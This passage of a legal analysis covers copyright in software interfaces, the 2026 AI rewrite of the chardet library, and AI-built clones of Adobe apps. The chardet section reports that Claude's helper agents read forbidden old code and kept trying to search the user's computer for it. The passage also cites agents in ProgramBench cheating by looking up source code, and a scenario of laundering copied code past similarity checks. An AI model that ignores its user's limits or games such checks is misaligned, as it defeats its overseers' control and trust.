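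Stahl found the Altai test unhelpful here because it encourages courts to look for expression in the parts of a menu before asking whether copyright can protect the menu as a whole. He treated the code differently from the menu because Borland could write its own code to match Lotus's functions but could not offer the same controls without using the same commands. His ruling did not cover the look of Lotus's screens, which had little effect on how people operated the program.

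The Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1996. A tie leaves the lower court's decision in place but sets no national precedent, so *Lotus* binds only the federal courts in Massachusetts, three other New England states and Puerto Rico.

### Declaring code and implementing code

Programmers use the interface in the Google case to call code that somebody else has written. For example, a Java programmer who needs the larger of two numbers can type `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)`. This runs a method called `max`, which belongs to a class called `Math` in a package called `java.lang`.

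The method has two parts. The first is a line of declaring code, which, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Google LLC v. Oracle Am., Inc* (2021) explains, gives a task its name and its place in the system:

`public static int max(int x, int y)`

This line also states that the method takes two whole numbers and returns one. The second part is the implementing code, which does the work:

`{ if (x > y) return x; else return y; }`

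A company that writes a compatible replacement can do the comparison however it likes. It might start with y and switch to x if x is larger. But if it renames the method "larger", or moves it to a class called Numbers, `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)` no longer refers to an existing method, and every program that contains the call stops working. The inputs must also match in number and type. The input names x and y are about the only things in the declaring line that the company can safely change.

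The same is true of the customer-sorting program, whose clone must keep the name "sort_customers" so that the shop's billing program still works. The maintainer of the open-source library chardet kept the old interface for the same reason when an AI rewrote the code in 2026.

### What Google copied

Google bought a startup called Android in 2005 and set out to build a free software platform for smartphones. About six million programmers already knew Java, which belonged to Sun Microsystems, and Google wanted them to write Android applications. Google tried to license Java from Sun, but the talks failed, apparently because Sun wanted Java programs to run on any Java device and Google did not want to impose that rule on Android.

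About 100 Google engineers then spent more than three years building the platform. They wrote millions of lines of new code, including all the implementing code at issue. But they copied roughly 11,500 lines of declaring code from 37 Java packages, along with Sun's grouping of methods into classes and packages. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and soon sued Google, eventually seeking $8.8 billion.

The first jury could not agree on fair use. The trial judge then ruled that copyright didn't protect the declaring code because it was a system or method of operation. The Federal Circuit, which had the case because of Oracle's patent claims, reversed him in 2014. It reasoned that Google could have written its own declaring code and organized the tasks differently, the kind of argument Stahl had called immaterial.

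A second jury found that Google's copying was fair use. The Federal Circuit reversed that result too in 2018, because Google had copied the lines word for word and put them to the same use in a rival product, which the judges considered unfair. Google appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and won by six votes to two in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021).

### How the majority weighed fair use

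Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, started with the nature of the copied work. Programmers who write implementing code need skills such as making a task run quickly without draining a phone's battery. Those who write declaring code try to find names that other programmers will remember, and much of the code's value comes from the time those other programmers spend learning it. He concluded that declaring code was, "if copyrightable at all", further from the core of copyright than most code.

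Breyer admitted that Google's purpose in using the lines was partly the same as Sun's, to let programmers call up ready-made tasks. But he reasoned that almost any reuse of a program would fail to qualify as fair use if the analysis stopped there. Google had taken only what was useful on a smartphone and had used it to create a new platform. Witnesses had also told the jury that companies often reuse each other's interfaces and that Sun had done so when it created Java.

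Whether the 11,500 lines Google copied were a large amount depended on what the court compared them with. They were virtually all the declaring code for hundreds of tasks, but only 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the whole Java interface and the code behind it. Breyer preferred the second comparison because the declaring code exists to call up the rest. The Federal Circuit had calculated that Google needed only 170 lines to make the Java language usable. Breyer replied that Google wanted programmers to be able to use what they already knew, which required copying far more lines.

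On market harm, Breyer relied on evidence that Sun was badly placed to enter the smartphone business. Its former chief executive had testified that Android was not the reason Sun failed to build a smartphone. Breyer also thought Android's profits had much to do with the effort programmers had put into learning Java, and he saw no sign that Congress meant copyright to reward Oracle for other people's learning. He wrote that enforcing the copyright would turn the declaring code into "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs", to which only Oracle would have the key.

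### The dissent: Oracle's lost market

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, argued that the majority had overlooked Oracle's enormous losses. Oracle charged manufacturers to install Java on their devices, while Google gave Android away and made money mainly from advertising. Amazon had been paying for Java on its Kindle readers, but after Android's release it used the free alternative to negotiate a 97.5% discount. Samsung's contract with Oracle fell from $40 million to about $1 million.

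Thomas also thought it was irrelevant whether Sun could have built a successful smartphone. Just as a novelist who cannot make films can still sell the film rights, Oracle could have licensed its code to a company that made phone software. Google had tried to get such a license at least four times.

Breyer's opinion doesn't mention the Amazon or Samsung figures, which is a weakness in its account of the market. But the figures don't show how much of the loss came from the copied lines. Manufacturers had less reason to pay for Java because Android was free, and a free Android with its own declaring code might also have forced Oracle to cut its prices. Thomas stressed that Apple and Microsoft had built mobile systems without copying Java's declaring code. That supports his view that Google could have built Android without copying it, but it also suggests that Oracle could have lost business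 to a competitor that copied nothing.

He also rejected the argument about programmers' learning. He wrote that actors spend time learning a Broadway script, but a large theater may not copy a smaller theater's script to lure its actors away.

### What the Court did not decide

Google asked the Court to rule that copyright doesn't cover declaring code. Breyer declined and assumed "purely for argument's sake" that the whole Java interface was eligible for copyright. He explained that because technology and business were changing quickly, the Court should answer no more than it had to. Thomas suspected that the majority avoided the issue because its fair use reasoning made no sense if declaring code was protected.

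The courts' answers so far do not add up to a national rule:

| Decision | Can copyright protect the interface? | Was the copying lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| First Circuit, *Lotus* (1995) | No, it is a method of operation | Yes |
| Federal Circuit, first Google ruling (2014) | Yes | Sent back for a trial on fair use |
| Federal Circuit, second Google ruling (2018) | Already decided | No, not fair use |
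| Supreme Court, Google (2021) | Assumed, not decided | Yes, fair use |

The Supreme Court has therefore never overturned the Federal Circuit's view that an interface can be copyrighted, though other appeals courts are free to reject it. The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) calls the holding "relatively narrow" as a formal matter. The law professor Lunney notes that the Court cautioned that its decision might apply only to software, and perhaps only to this dispute. A company that copies an interface has to show that its own copying is fair use or persuade a court to follow *Lotus*.

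### Warhol v. Goldsmith: substitutes need a reason

The Court returned to fair use two years later in a case about a portrait. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol later based a series of pictures on her photograph. She had licensed the photograph for only one illustration. In 2016 Warhol's foundation charged the publisher Condé Nast $10,000 to put another picture from the series on the cover of a magazine about Prince.

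In *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that the first fair use factor favored Goldsmith. Justice Sotomayor wrote that both works served the same purpose in this setting because both illustrated magazine stories about Prince. Warhol's new style and message weren't enough to make the purpose different. If a commercial copy has much the same purpose as the original, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

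Ochoa expected this decision to be far more consequential than the Google ruling (*U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*, 2023). The digital rights group EFF was pleased that the decision expressly reaffirmed the Google ruling. Both reactions are reasonable, because Sotomayor kept the Google result but explained it more narrowly. Parts of Breyer's opinion suggest that a use is transformative if it helps people create new products, but Sotomayor denied that innovation alone had been enough. In her reading, Google had used the code in a "distinct and different" environment and had good reasons to copy it, because programs need shared interfaces to communicate and programmers need them to apply their skills.

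Justice Kagan, who had joined Breyer's opinion, disagreed with this account in her dissent, writing that the Google Court "would have told this one to go back to school". Thomas and Alito, the two dissenters in the Google case, joined Sotomayor's majority.

### A drop-in clone in the same market

Suppose the customer-sorting program has 400 commands that other programs can call, arranged in a dozen groups. An AI agent writes new code for a clone that accepts all 400 commands, and the clone's maker sells it to the same shops for a tenth of the price. The shops' billing programs work with the clone without any changes.

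If copyright covers the commands, the sorting clone's maker needs fair use. Breyer's opinion helps on two factors, because the commands are as functional as Java's declaring code and are a small part of the program. But the clone does the same job on the same computers for the same customers, so its maker can't claim to have built a new platform. Even Connectix could argue that its software let people play PlayStation games on a different kind of machine. Breyer also wrote that he was not changing the Court's earlier decisions on "knockoff" products. After *Warhol*, the clone's maker would need a strong independent reason for copying.

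The obvious reason to copy an interface is that customers have already learned it. This argument is weaker when AI agents write most of the code that uses the interface. An agent can read the manual for a new set of 400 commands in seconds and convert a company's scripts in an afternoon. If switching is that easy, the owner's copyright does little to lock customers in, and the clone's maker could have invented its own commands. The maker might reply that models have also learned popular interfaces and make more mistakes with unfamiliar ones. That may be true, but it's doubtful that Breyer's concern for programmers' investment extends to what a model learned in training. Whether the training was itself fair use is a separate question.

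The owner's case is also weaker if customers can easily learn new commands. They could then switch to a clone with different commands, so copying the commands wins the clone's maker few extra sales. The owner loses business mainly because the clone is cheap and works well, which is the kind of loss Canby disregarded in the Sony case. A court that looked carefully at the source of the loss, as Breyer did, could find that copying the interface did little harm, even if the clone ruined the owner.

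*Lotus* would help the clone's maker more. Borland's Quattro competed directly with Lotus 1-2-3, and Borland lost on fair use at trial, but it won on appeal because the court held that nobody could own the commands. Under that reasoning, it doesn't matter whether the clone is a substitute or who does the relearning. The Texas case against WPL could have tested this reasoning on a modern product, but the court decided it on SAS's refusal to specify what was protected.

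A maker could avoid the dispute by giving the clone its own commands and supplying an agent to convert each customer's scripts. An owner could use this new option to argue that copying the interface was never necessary. A shop can let an agent rewrite its own scripts, but the billing program belongs to another company, and the shop may have neither its source code nor permission to change it. If that program sends only "sort_customers", the clone has to recognize the name. The maker's best fair use argument is therefore compatibility with programs its customers cannot change, and better AI agents do little to weaken that argument.

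## The chardet rewrite: an AI replaces an open-source library

Chardet is a Python library that other programs use to detect a file's character encoding. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, replaced it with a version that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had written in five days. He kept the name and interface so that other programs could use the new version without changes. But he swapped the old copyleft license for one with almost no conditions, and the original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard had no right to do this. Pilgrim is probably wrong on the published evidence, although the rewrite wasn't done in a clean room and it's doubtful whether anyone owns the new code.

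### A license nobody could change

Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding matches the numbers to characters. For example, the bytes C4 and E3 (in hexadecimal) are the Chinese character for "you" in the encoding GB2312, but they are invalid in UTF-8, the most common encoding on the web. Chardet guesses a text's encoding from clues like this and statistics about each language. It has more than 130 million downloads a month, partly because a popular library for fetching web pages has long relied on it, as Blanchard explains in elvex's *He rewrote chardet with Claude. The internet blew up. Here's his take* (2026).

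Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by translating Mozilla's encoding detector into Python. Mozilla's code was under the LGPL at the time. A company may use an LGPL library in a closed product, but if it distributes a modified version of the library, that version must stay under the LGPL. A translation is a derivative work, so Pilgrim had to use the LGPL too. He withdrew from the public internet in 2011, and Blanchard took over chardet the following year.

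Blanchard wanted chardet to join Python's standard library, which comes with every copy of Python. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, considered the idea in 2015, but chardet's license, the LGPL, ruled it out. Changing the license would normally have required permission from everyone who had contributed code, and nobody knew how to reach Pilgrim. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard's 2021 complaint that there was no real way to change it.

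### Five days of work

Blanchard's *chardet rewrite controversy* gives the fullest account of the rewrite. He began with a list of requirements typed on his phone. The new version had to keep the name chardet and the public interface, use no GPL or LGPL code, score well on chardet's test files and run fast. He used Claude to turn the list into a design document, then started Claude in an empty code repository and told it not to look at the existing chardet code. He reviewed and tested what Claude produced but did not write the code by hand. He thinks doing the job alone would have taken months at best.

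Blanchard released the result as version 7.0.0 on 2 March. According to the original release notes in chardet's *Changelog* (2026), it was 41 times faster than version 6.0.0. It correctly identified the encoding of 96.8% of 2,179 test files, up 2.3 percentage points.

The design had also changed. The old version ran dozens of small detectors side by side. Each read the file a byte at a time and kept a running confidence score, and the highest score determined the result. The new version has 12 stages that run one after another, and each either settles the answer or rules out some encodings. To check whether bytes were valid in an East Asian encoding, the old code stepped through handwritten tables. The new code tries to decode the bytes with Python and drops the encoding if that fails. It has about 4,000 lines of Python, compared with about 10,600 in version 6.0.0 plus 282,800 lines of automatically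 generated language data.

### What Claude read

On 4 March Pilgrim reappeared and opened a complaint on GitHub titled "No right to relicense this project". Willison (2026) quotes both sides in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Pilgrim argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL. He considered Blanchard's claim of a complete rewrite irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original.

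Blanchard replied that he had started with "no access to the old source tree". That was not the whole story. Willison noticed that the published plan for the rewrite referred to a file from the old version, and Blanchard later went through the transcripts and listed every time that Claude had read old code:

| Date | What Claude read | Why | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | A file that sorts encodings into historical eras | Blanchard told it to | The era of each encoding |
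| 25 February | Two files for preparing language data | Blanchard told it to | Character substitutions, and which languages use which encodings |
| 26 February | The opening file of two old versions | Blanchard asked for a speed comparison with them | Names and types of settings |
| 27 February | The opening file and the 567-line file that coordinates detection, both in full | Claude's helper agents decided to | Default values, a table of renamed encodings and parts of the interface |

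Blanchard's summary is slightly more favorable to him than his log. He writes that in three sessions, helper agents read old code despite his instructions. The log covers five sessions, and in three of them he had told Claude to fetch or read the files.

The reading on 27 February is the most serious, because the coordinating file contains structural ideas that go back to Mozilla. But Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier, so the file can't have shaped the engine's original design. Blanchard says Claude never opened the old detectors, their hand-written tables or their frequency data during the rewrite. It did run old versions to observe their output, which is ordinary black-box study.

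Claude worked mainly from Blanchard's design and the old version's behavior, but it also read some of the old code. On the first day, Blanchard twice refused to let a helper agent look for the old code on his computer. The attempts stopped only after he moved the new repository to a separate folder. ProgramBench reports similar behavior by agents that looked up source code after being told not to cheat.

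### Pilgrim's claim and Fontana's reply

The LGPL is a copyright license, so it binds only people who do something that copyright restricts. If the new version contains none of the old version's protected expression, Blanchard didn't need a license and can't have violated one. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, wrote that he saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected material that survived in version 7.0.0 or offered another workable theory. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker, an open-source licensing lawyer, says Fontana is probably right.

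Blanchard's main evidence comes from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. It found a maximum similarity of 1.30% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, whereas most earlier releases were more than 80% similar to the one before. It found only three matching passages: a block of import statements, standard command-line setup, and a list that happened to have the same punctuation as some unrelated code.

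Blanchard also reports an average similarity of 0.04%, which is much less informative than the maximum. The average had already fallen to 3.3% in version 6.0.0 because he added so much other material, even though the detection code was unchanged and still under the LGPL. The maximum for that release was 80%.

Corbet points out that even a low maximum score doesn't rule out copying, because a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low. The change of design is therefore better evidence than any percentage, since Claude replaced the structure that a translator would have kept. Blanchard notes that Google's and Firefox's separately written detectors use many of the same techniques as the new version. Under the Altai test, the techniques therefore likely come from the task.

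Some parts of the old version did survive, including the interface and a table that pairs old encodings with their modern equivalents. The interface's status in American law is unsettled, although Blanchard could make the compatibility argument about as strongly as anyone, because many existing programs call chardet. He says that any programmer would arrive at the table's pairs independently. That may be true, but this appears to be the table that the helper agents read on 27 February, so he can't claim that Claude created it independently. He has better answers, because the pairs are largely facts and chardet's *Changelog* (2026) credits him with adding the renaming feature in 2022. Contributors to an open-source project usually keep the copyright in what they write, so he could license his own work again on new terms.

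### The name

Much of the anger was about the reuse of the chardet name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argued that if the code is independent, it should have its own identity. Corbet suggested that a new module called "detectchar" would have drawn far less criticism. Blanchard wanted users to get the faster version automatically, and he expected that many projects would never switch to a package with a new name.

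Keeping the chardet name doesn't make the code a derivative work. Trademark law governs names, and Meeker thinks Blanchard may control this one after maintaining the library for so long. But keeping the name forced the dispute on people who had no part in it. In *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, Feldroy (2026) describes seeing valid arguments on both sides and deciding it was simplest to remove chardet from another open-source project.

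### The maintainer's memory

The strongest fact in Pilgrim's favor is that Blanchard had worked on the old code for more than a decade. A clean room would have kept him away from the new code, but he admits there was no such separation. He wrote the specification, then reviewed and revised every part of the program. He says he used Claude partly to keep his habits from the old code from shaping the new one. That is plausible for the wording of the code but less plausible for its design.

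In court, though, Blanchard's familiarity with the old code would only prove access, and proof of access did not stop Altai from winning. The rule Pilgrim implies would also bar Blanchard from ever writing a new encoding detector because he had volunteered to maintain an old one. Willison recalls a comment calling that result absurd. Similarly, copyright law lets a programmer who moves to a competitor use what they learned at their old company, as long as they don't reproduce its code.

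His memory of the original does make any suspicious resemblance harder to explain away, because he could not say that the person in charge had never seen the code.

### The model's memory

Claude also knew chardet before it started the rewrite. Blanchard asked it to describe the library without files or internet access, and it explained most of the old design, including how the detectors step through a sequence of bytes. But it left out three of the detectors, got a formula wrong and made up names for things that have only numbers in the real code. Blanchard concluded that Claude understood the architecture but could not reliably reproduce the source. The test supports only the claim about architecture, because he asked for a description, not code.

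In March the kernel developer Christian Brauner asked on the Linux mailing list, under the heading *LLM based rewrites* (2026), whether anyone was monitoring such projects. Theodore Tso (2026), another kernel developer, replied that researchers had got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. In an AI rewrite, one AI could write a specification from a program's code, and a second AI could write the new program from the specification. Tso argued that if the second AI learned the original code in training, the new program may be too similar to the original, whether or not the procedure counts as a clean room.

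The Harry Potter figure shows that a model can retain a long text almost whole, but it doesn't show how much of chardet Claude retained. The novel is among the most copied books in the world, and the researchers were trying to extract it, whereas Blanchard was trying to avoid the old code. Evidence about code is less clear. Epoch AI, for example, could not rule out that memorization had helped the agents in its MirrorCode tests.

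The figure does undermine the logic of a clean room, because protected expression can reach the new code through the model's training, where no lawyer can check it. Suppose the customer-sorting program were open source and the specification contained only the instruction to match common nicknames. A model that had learned the source might still write out the owner's 300 names.

A company whose model was trained on the original therefore can't claim that the author of the new code never saw the old. It can still argue, as Altai did, that the new code contains nothing protected, and it can check this by comparing the two programs before release. Blanchard quotes Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source, as saying he would not reject an AI-written program because of legal risk if tests had confirmed its low similarity to other works. Such tests are easy when the original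 is open source. If it is closed, only the owner has the source code to compare, but the model is also less likely to have been trained on it.

Tso noticed that someone could abuse this check by letting an AI copy a program and then telling it to keep rewriting the code until nothing looked the same. The final version would pass a similarity test even though it began as a copy. Dishonest human programmers could always do this, but AI makes it easier on a large scale. Full transcripts like Blanchard's are valuable partly because they would reveal this kind of copying.

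### A clean room staffed by AI

A year before the dispute, Meeker's *AI Could Be Your Next Team for Clean Room Development* proposed using AI to staff clean rooms, because most companies can't spare two separate teams. The procedure starts in the usual way. If the new program has bugs, the team that wrote the specification may only confirm whether the specification is accurate. It may not suggest a fix, because a fix could carry over the original code.

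An AI can do either team's work. When the original is open source, Meeker finds it most interesting to have an AI write the specification, so that the human programmers never need to open the code. When the original is proprietary, she prefers to have an AI do the programming, because models have mostly not trained on proprietary code.

The weak point is Meeker's assumption that a model won't reproduce any one source if its training included enough others. The Harry Potter result is a clear exception. But her division of labor is safer than that assumption. If an AI only writes the specification, it doesn't matter what it has memorized, because the specification team is allowed to see the code anyway. The risk is greatest when an AI writes a replacement for an open-source program, which her procedure also permits.

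The service Malus (pronounced "malice") sells AI rewrites of open-source software. According to 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, one AI agent writes a specification of a project and another writes new code from it, for one cent per kilobyte. Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan created the service as satire after giving a talk at an open-source conference. Nolan had researched the economics of open source for years and wanted developers to take the threat seriously. The website mocks volunteers who expect credit for their work, but Nolan says paying customers do receive the code. The company had made "probably hundreds" of dollars when he spoke to 404 Media.

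The second agent was probably trained on most of the open-source projects a customer would choose, and separating it from the first agent doesn't change that. The buyer also gets no one to maintain the code. Mike McQuaid, who develops the open-source package manager Homebrew, told 404 Media that the result is a snapshot, with nobody who knows how it works or watches for security flaws. (Chardet avoided this problem because its maintainer did the rewrite, and he released three updates in the first three weeks.) Malus also promises its customers "corporate-friendly licensing", but it may not own any copyright in the code to license.

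### Who owns code that an AI wrote

American copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture because the applicant, Stephen Thaler, had named his AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

Thaler's case was simple because his application named no human author. Most people who use AI contribute something, and the Copyright Office addressed their situation in a January 2025 report. The Free Software Foundation Europe's guide *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that prompts alone do not make the user an author. A person can own the parts they wrote, and may own creative changes to the output or a creative arrangement of it. Most EU governments took a similar view in 2024, while the UK and Ireland are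 exceptions.

Claude wrote the code. Blanchard chose the requirements and the general approach, but those are mostly ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. A later version of chardet's changelog credits the rewrite to "Dan Blanchard via Claude". He may own the copyright in a few parts, such as the data tables he had written for earlier versions, but he would struggle to claim it in the rest.

If nobody owns a piece of code, nobody can attach conditions to it. Blanchard first used the MIT license, whose main condition is that copies keep the copyright notice. On 24 March he switched every 7.x release to 0BSD, which has no conditions. This was a sensible way around the problem, because users may now do as they like whether or not a copyright exists. But if any of Pilgrim's protected code survived in the new version, he would still own it, so the switch doesn't answer his objection.

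A company that wants to sell an AI-written clone has more to lose. In Pluralistic's *The (other) problem with automatic conversion of free software to proprietary software*, the writer Cory Doctorow argues that a customer could resell the program at a 99% discount and the company could not stop them, even with a license agreement.

Doctorow is probably right about copyright but too confident about contracts. In *ProCD*, the Seventh Circuit enforced a license on a database of telephone listings even though it assumed that copyright did not protect them. The seller of a clone could likewise sue a customer who had agreed not to resell it. But the seller could do little about strangers who found a copy online. So it would be better off having programmers write or substantially revise important parts of the code, and keeping the source secret.

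### What copyleft loses

A company can use copyleft code and share its changes, or it can write its own version. Writing a large program used to cost so much that many companies accepted the license. If an agent can write a replacement in a few days, a company can keep its changes to itself, and the volunteers lose the improvements that the license was meant to bring them. Blanchard concedes that AI seriously weakens copyleft as a means of enforcement.

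Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) goes further and argues that AI lets people put any open-source code under any license. This is an exaggeration, because the rewriter still has to produce code free of the original's expression, and may then have no copyright to support their own license.

That second limit is Doctorow's main reason for thinking the danger is overstated. He argues that when a company rewrites a copyleft program with AI, anyone may copy the result, so free software isn't badly harmed. He also points out that free software supporters built their movement on rewriting, since GNU/Linux began as a replacement for Unix. But his argument depends on other people being able to get the code, and he accepts that a company could run the rewritten program on its own servers, or lock it inside a device, without sharing the code.

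Meeker offers a different defense in *Malus*, arguing that copyleft has been declining for two decades because developers prefer permissive licenses, and that companies now share code mainly because it saves them work. A company that rewrites the Linux kernel to escape its license must maintain the rewrite alone. She cites a Linux Foundation estimate that a private version of an open-source project costs an average of $258,000 in labor per release. That cost is a good reason not to rewrite Linux today, but the estimate assumes 5,160 hours of work, and agents that make rewriting less work should do the same for maintenance. The argument is also weaker for small libraries like chardet.

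Meeker does expect one business model to suffer. Under dual licensing, which MySQL pioneered, a company gives its program away under the GPL and sells a separate license to customers who don't want to share their changes. Those customers could now pay for a rewrite instead. She says few companies still depend on this model.

At least one project has responded by adopting copyleft. Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on recent Macs, announced in November 2026 that it was moving all its code from the MIT license to the GPL. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), the project had found people publishing its unfinished code without credit, or using AI to rewrite it and hide where it came from. The project said the MIT license explicitly allows this. The license does let people sell the result without sharing their changes, but anyone who copies a substantial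 part must keep the copyright notice.

The GPL gives Asahi a stronger claim against people who disguise its code, since a disguised copy is still a derivative work, but it won't stop someone whose agent writes a genuinely new program. The change also hurts developers who did nothing wrong. OpenBSD, another free operating system, relies on Asahi's software to start up on Apple's machines, and Asahi had originally chosen the MIT license largely so that projects like OpenBSD could reuse its code.

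## ArtCraft: AI-built copies of Adobe's and Microsoft's applications

In October 2026 a small company called ArtCraft released free programs that imitate Photoshop and six other Adobe applications, including their controls. Many Photoshop users have relied on the same menus and shortcuts for decades. ArtCraft says it copied none of Adobe's code. If that is true, Adobe's main copyright complaint would be about the screens, which were not an issue with chardet because it runs inside other programs and has no screen of its own. Courts have given the screens of working programs much less protection than those of games.

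### Seven Adobe applications, then Office

On 3 October Brandon Thomas announced that he had "vibe coded" replacements for seven Adobe applications, meaning that he told an AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, what he wanted and let it write the code in Rust. Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) matches PhotoCraft to Photoshop, LightCraft to Lightroom, VectorCraft to Illustrator, FilmCraft to Premiere Pro, EffectCraft to After Effects, DesignCraft to InDesign and PdfCraft to Acrobat Pro. All seven are open source and work on files on the user's computer.

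Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 eleven days before the announcement. Guadamuz thinks building the suite that quickly would prove some amazing capabilities, but Thomas may have started earlier with another model. *Adobe in Trouble After Someone Reverse Engineered Adobe Creative Suite* (Wilkins, 2026) credits a team of four in Atlanta, although some reports describe a solo developer.

By 13 October ArtCraft had added programs for audio and engineering drawings, as well as WordCraft, GridCraft and DeckCraft, which handle documents, spreadsheets and presentations as Microsoft Office does. Harper (2026), in *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office*, describes Thomas as a software engineer with 15 years' experience. Harper also says ArtCraft sells optional subscriptions that include AI usage, so the free programs may bring in paying customers.

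### How finished the programs are

Thomas promoted the programs on Reddit well before professionals could rely on them. Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude* reported that he planned to match Adobe's applications completely within a month. But on the programmers' forum Hacker News, he said the project was not "anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). According to PhotoCraft's own roadmap, the program is 45% ready for real work, and AI agents need an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more hours to match Photoshop fully.

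One agent working day and night would need three to six months for that, and ten agents in parallel could in theory finish in 10 to 17 days. Opus 4.7's reconstruction of gotree cost about $18 an hour, and at that rate the remaining work would cost between $40,000 and $75,000. These estimates are very rough, because agents working in parallel interfere with each other's work and developers tend to underestimate how much is left to do.

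The developers' earlier estimates had emphasized how many of Photoshop's features PhotoCraft offered, but a brush that draws correctly can still be unpleasant to use for an hour. According to Popular AI, after users had tried the programs, the developers separated the number of features from readiness for real work and arrived at the much lower score.

Independent testers found much the same. Popular AI concluded that the suite could not yet replace Adobe's for most professionals. PhotoCraft handled basic and moderate editing, VectorCraft handled ordinary drawing, and PdfCraft handled everyday PDF tasks. EffectCraft and DesignCraft had many of the familiar commands, but both failed at core professional work.

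Tedium's *What ArtCraft's Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) describes the programs as small and fast, and reports editing an image within a couple of minutes. But the color pickers and secondary menus were rough, and DesignCraft did not detect the reviewer's fonts until he installed an update. In *Software is over*, Downes (2026) tried LightCraft, which could not import the raw files from his camera. That is a serious gap in a replacement for Lightroom, since many photographers use Lightroom mainly to process raw files.

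ArtCraft updates the programs so often that these verdicts may already be out of date. But on 12 November, *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation* (Rao, 2026) still described the programs as in development. Neither Adobe nor Microsoft appears to have sued by early December.

### The clean room claim

ArtCraft calls its programs clean-room reimplementations. Guadamuz explains that this means the developers worked from public specifications and from observing Adobe's software, without copying its code or assets. That describes black-box study, and if nobody at ArtCraft read Adobe's code, the company did not need the two separate teams of a traditional clean room.

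One public specification covers PSD, Photoshop's file format. Adobe publishes it so that other companies can read and write PSD files, and would have little basis for objecting that PhotoCraft does so. But the specification "does not explain how to interpret the data". It might give the location of a drop shadow's settings in the file, but not how Photoshop draws the shadow. Somebody presumably learned that by running Photoshop and comparing the results, and would have had to accept Adobe's license terms first, as WPL accepted SAS's.

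The missing explanation may also account for an oddity in the test results. ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft*, the program's web page, reports that the program can open and save 134 of 135 real files without changing a byte. Yet Popular AI found that exchanging PSD files was PhotoCraft's biggest weakness for professionals. Both can be true, because a program can preserve data it doesn't understand without being able to display or edit it properly.

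Anyone can read ArtCraft's finished code, but only Adobe can compare it with Adobe's own. Guadamuz adds that outsiders don't know how much of the code Claude generated, how closely Thomas directed it, or whether the clean-room process would stand up to scrutiny. He thinks there may be litigation, but that the facts are too uncertain for detailed legal analysis. Full transcripts, like the ones Blanchard searched in the chardet dispute, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

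Guadamuz also asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities. According to its reply, it can't always detect when its code resembles something from its training, so it can't guarantee a "clean" result. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with research on memorization.

Claude probably saw little of Adobe's own code in training. The Computer History Museum published the source code of the first version of Photoshop, from 1990, but most of it is in Pascal and would be of little use in a modern Rust program. Claude more likely learned from open-source image editors such as GIMP and Krita, which are licensed under the GPL. If PhotoCraft contains memorized code, it may well belong to volunteers who were competing with Adobe.

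Even a perfect clean room would not settle a dispute about the screens. Copying a program's controls requires looking at them, so ArtCraft could not claim to have arrived at Photoshop's layout independently. It would have to argue that copyright does not protect the layout.

### Apple v. Microsoft: a screen for getting work done

The leading case on that question is *Apple v. Microsoft*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1994. Apple's Lisa and Macintosh computers showed files as pictures on an on-screen desktop, and users worked with windows, icons and menus instead of typing commands. In 1985 Apple licensed Microsoft to use the displays in the first version of Windows, both in that version and in later programs. The next versions looked more like a Macintosh, and their windows could overlap instead of only sitting side by side. Apple sued in 1988.

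Apple listed 189 similarities, and the trial court found that the license covered 179 of them. Apple argued that the court should judge the "look and feel" of the whole interface instead of analyzing its parts separately. Judge Rymer, writing for the Ninth Circuit, agreed that a collection of unprotected parts can have some protection as a whole. But she held that a court must first identify which parts the owner can't claim, because that determines how strong the protection is.

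Little was left after that step. Apple could not own the idea of a desktop on a screen, which had come from Xerox, or overlapping windows, since there are only a couple of sensible ways to show several windows at once. Rymer held that when a designer has so few choices, a rival infringes only if its work as a whole is virtually identical, and Apple lost under that standard.

### Tetris v. Xio: a screen for play

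The owner of a game's screens did much better in *Tetris Holding v. Xio Interactive* (2012). Xio sold an iPhone game called *Mino*, in which players fit falling blocks together to complete rows, as they do in *Tetris*. Xio admitted copying *Tetris* but said it had studied copyright law and taken only the rules and functions, which copyright doesn't protect.

Judge Wolfson, of the federal trial court in New Jersey, agreed that copyright did not protect the rules, so anyone may make a game in which blocks fall, the player turns them and completed rows disappear. But she held that those rules did not determine how the game looks. Xio had copied the board's dimensions, ten squares wide and twenty high, and used nearly the same bright, beveled blocks and the same faint outline showing where a block will land. She ruled for Tetris without a trial.

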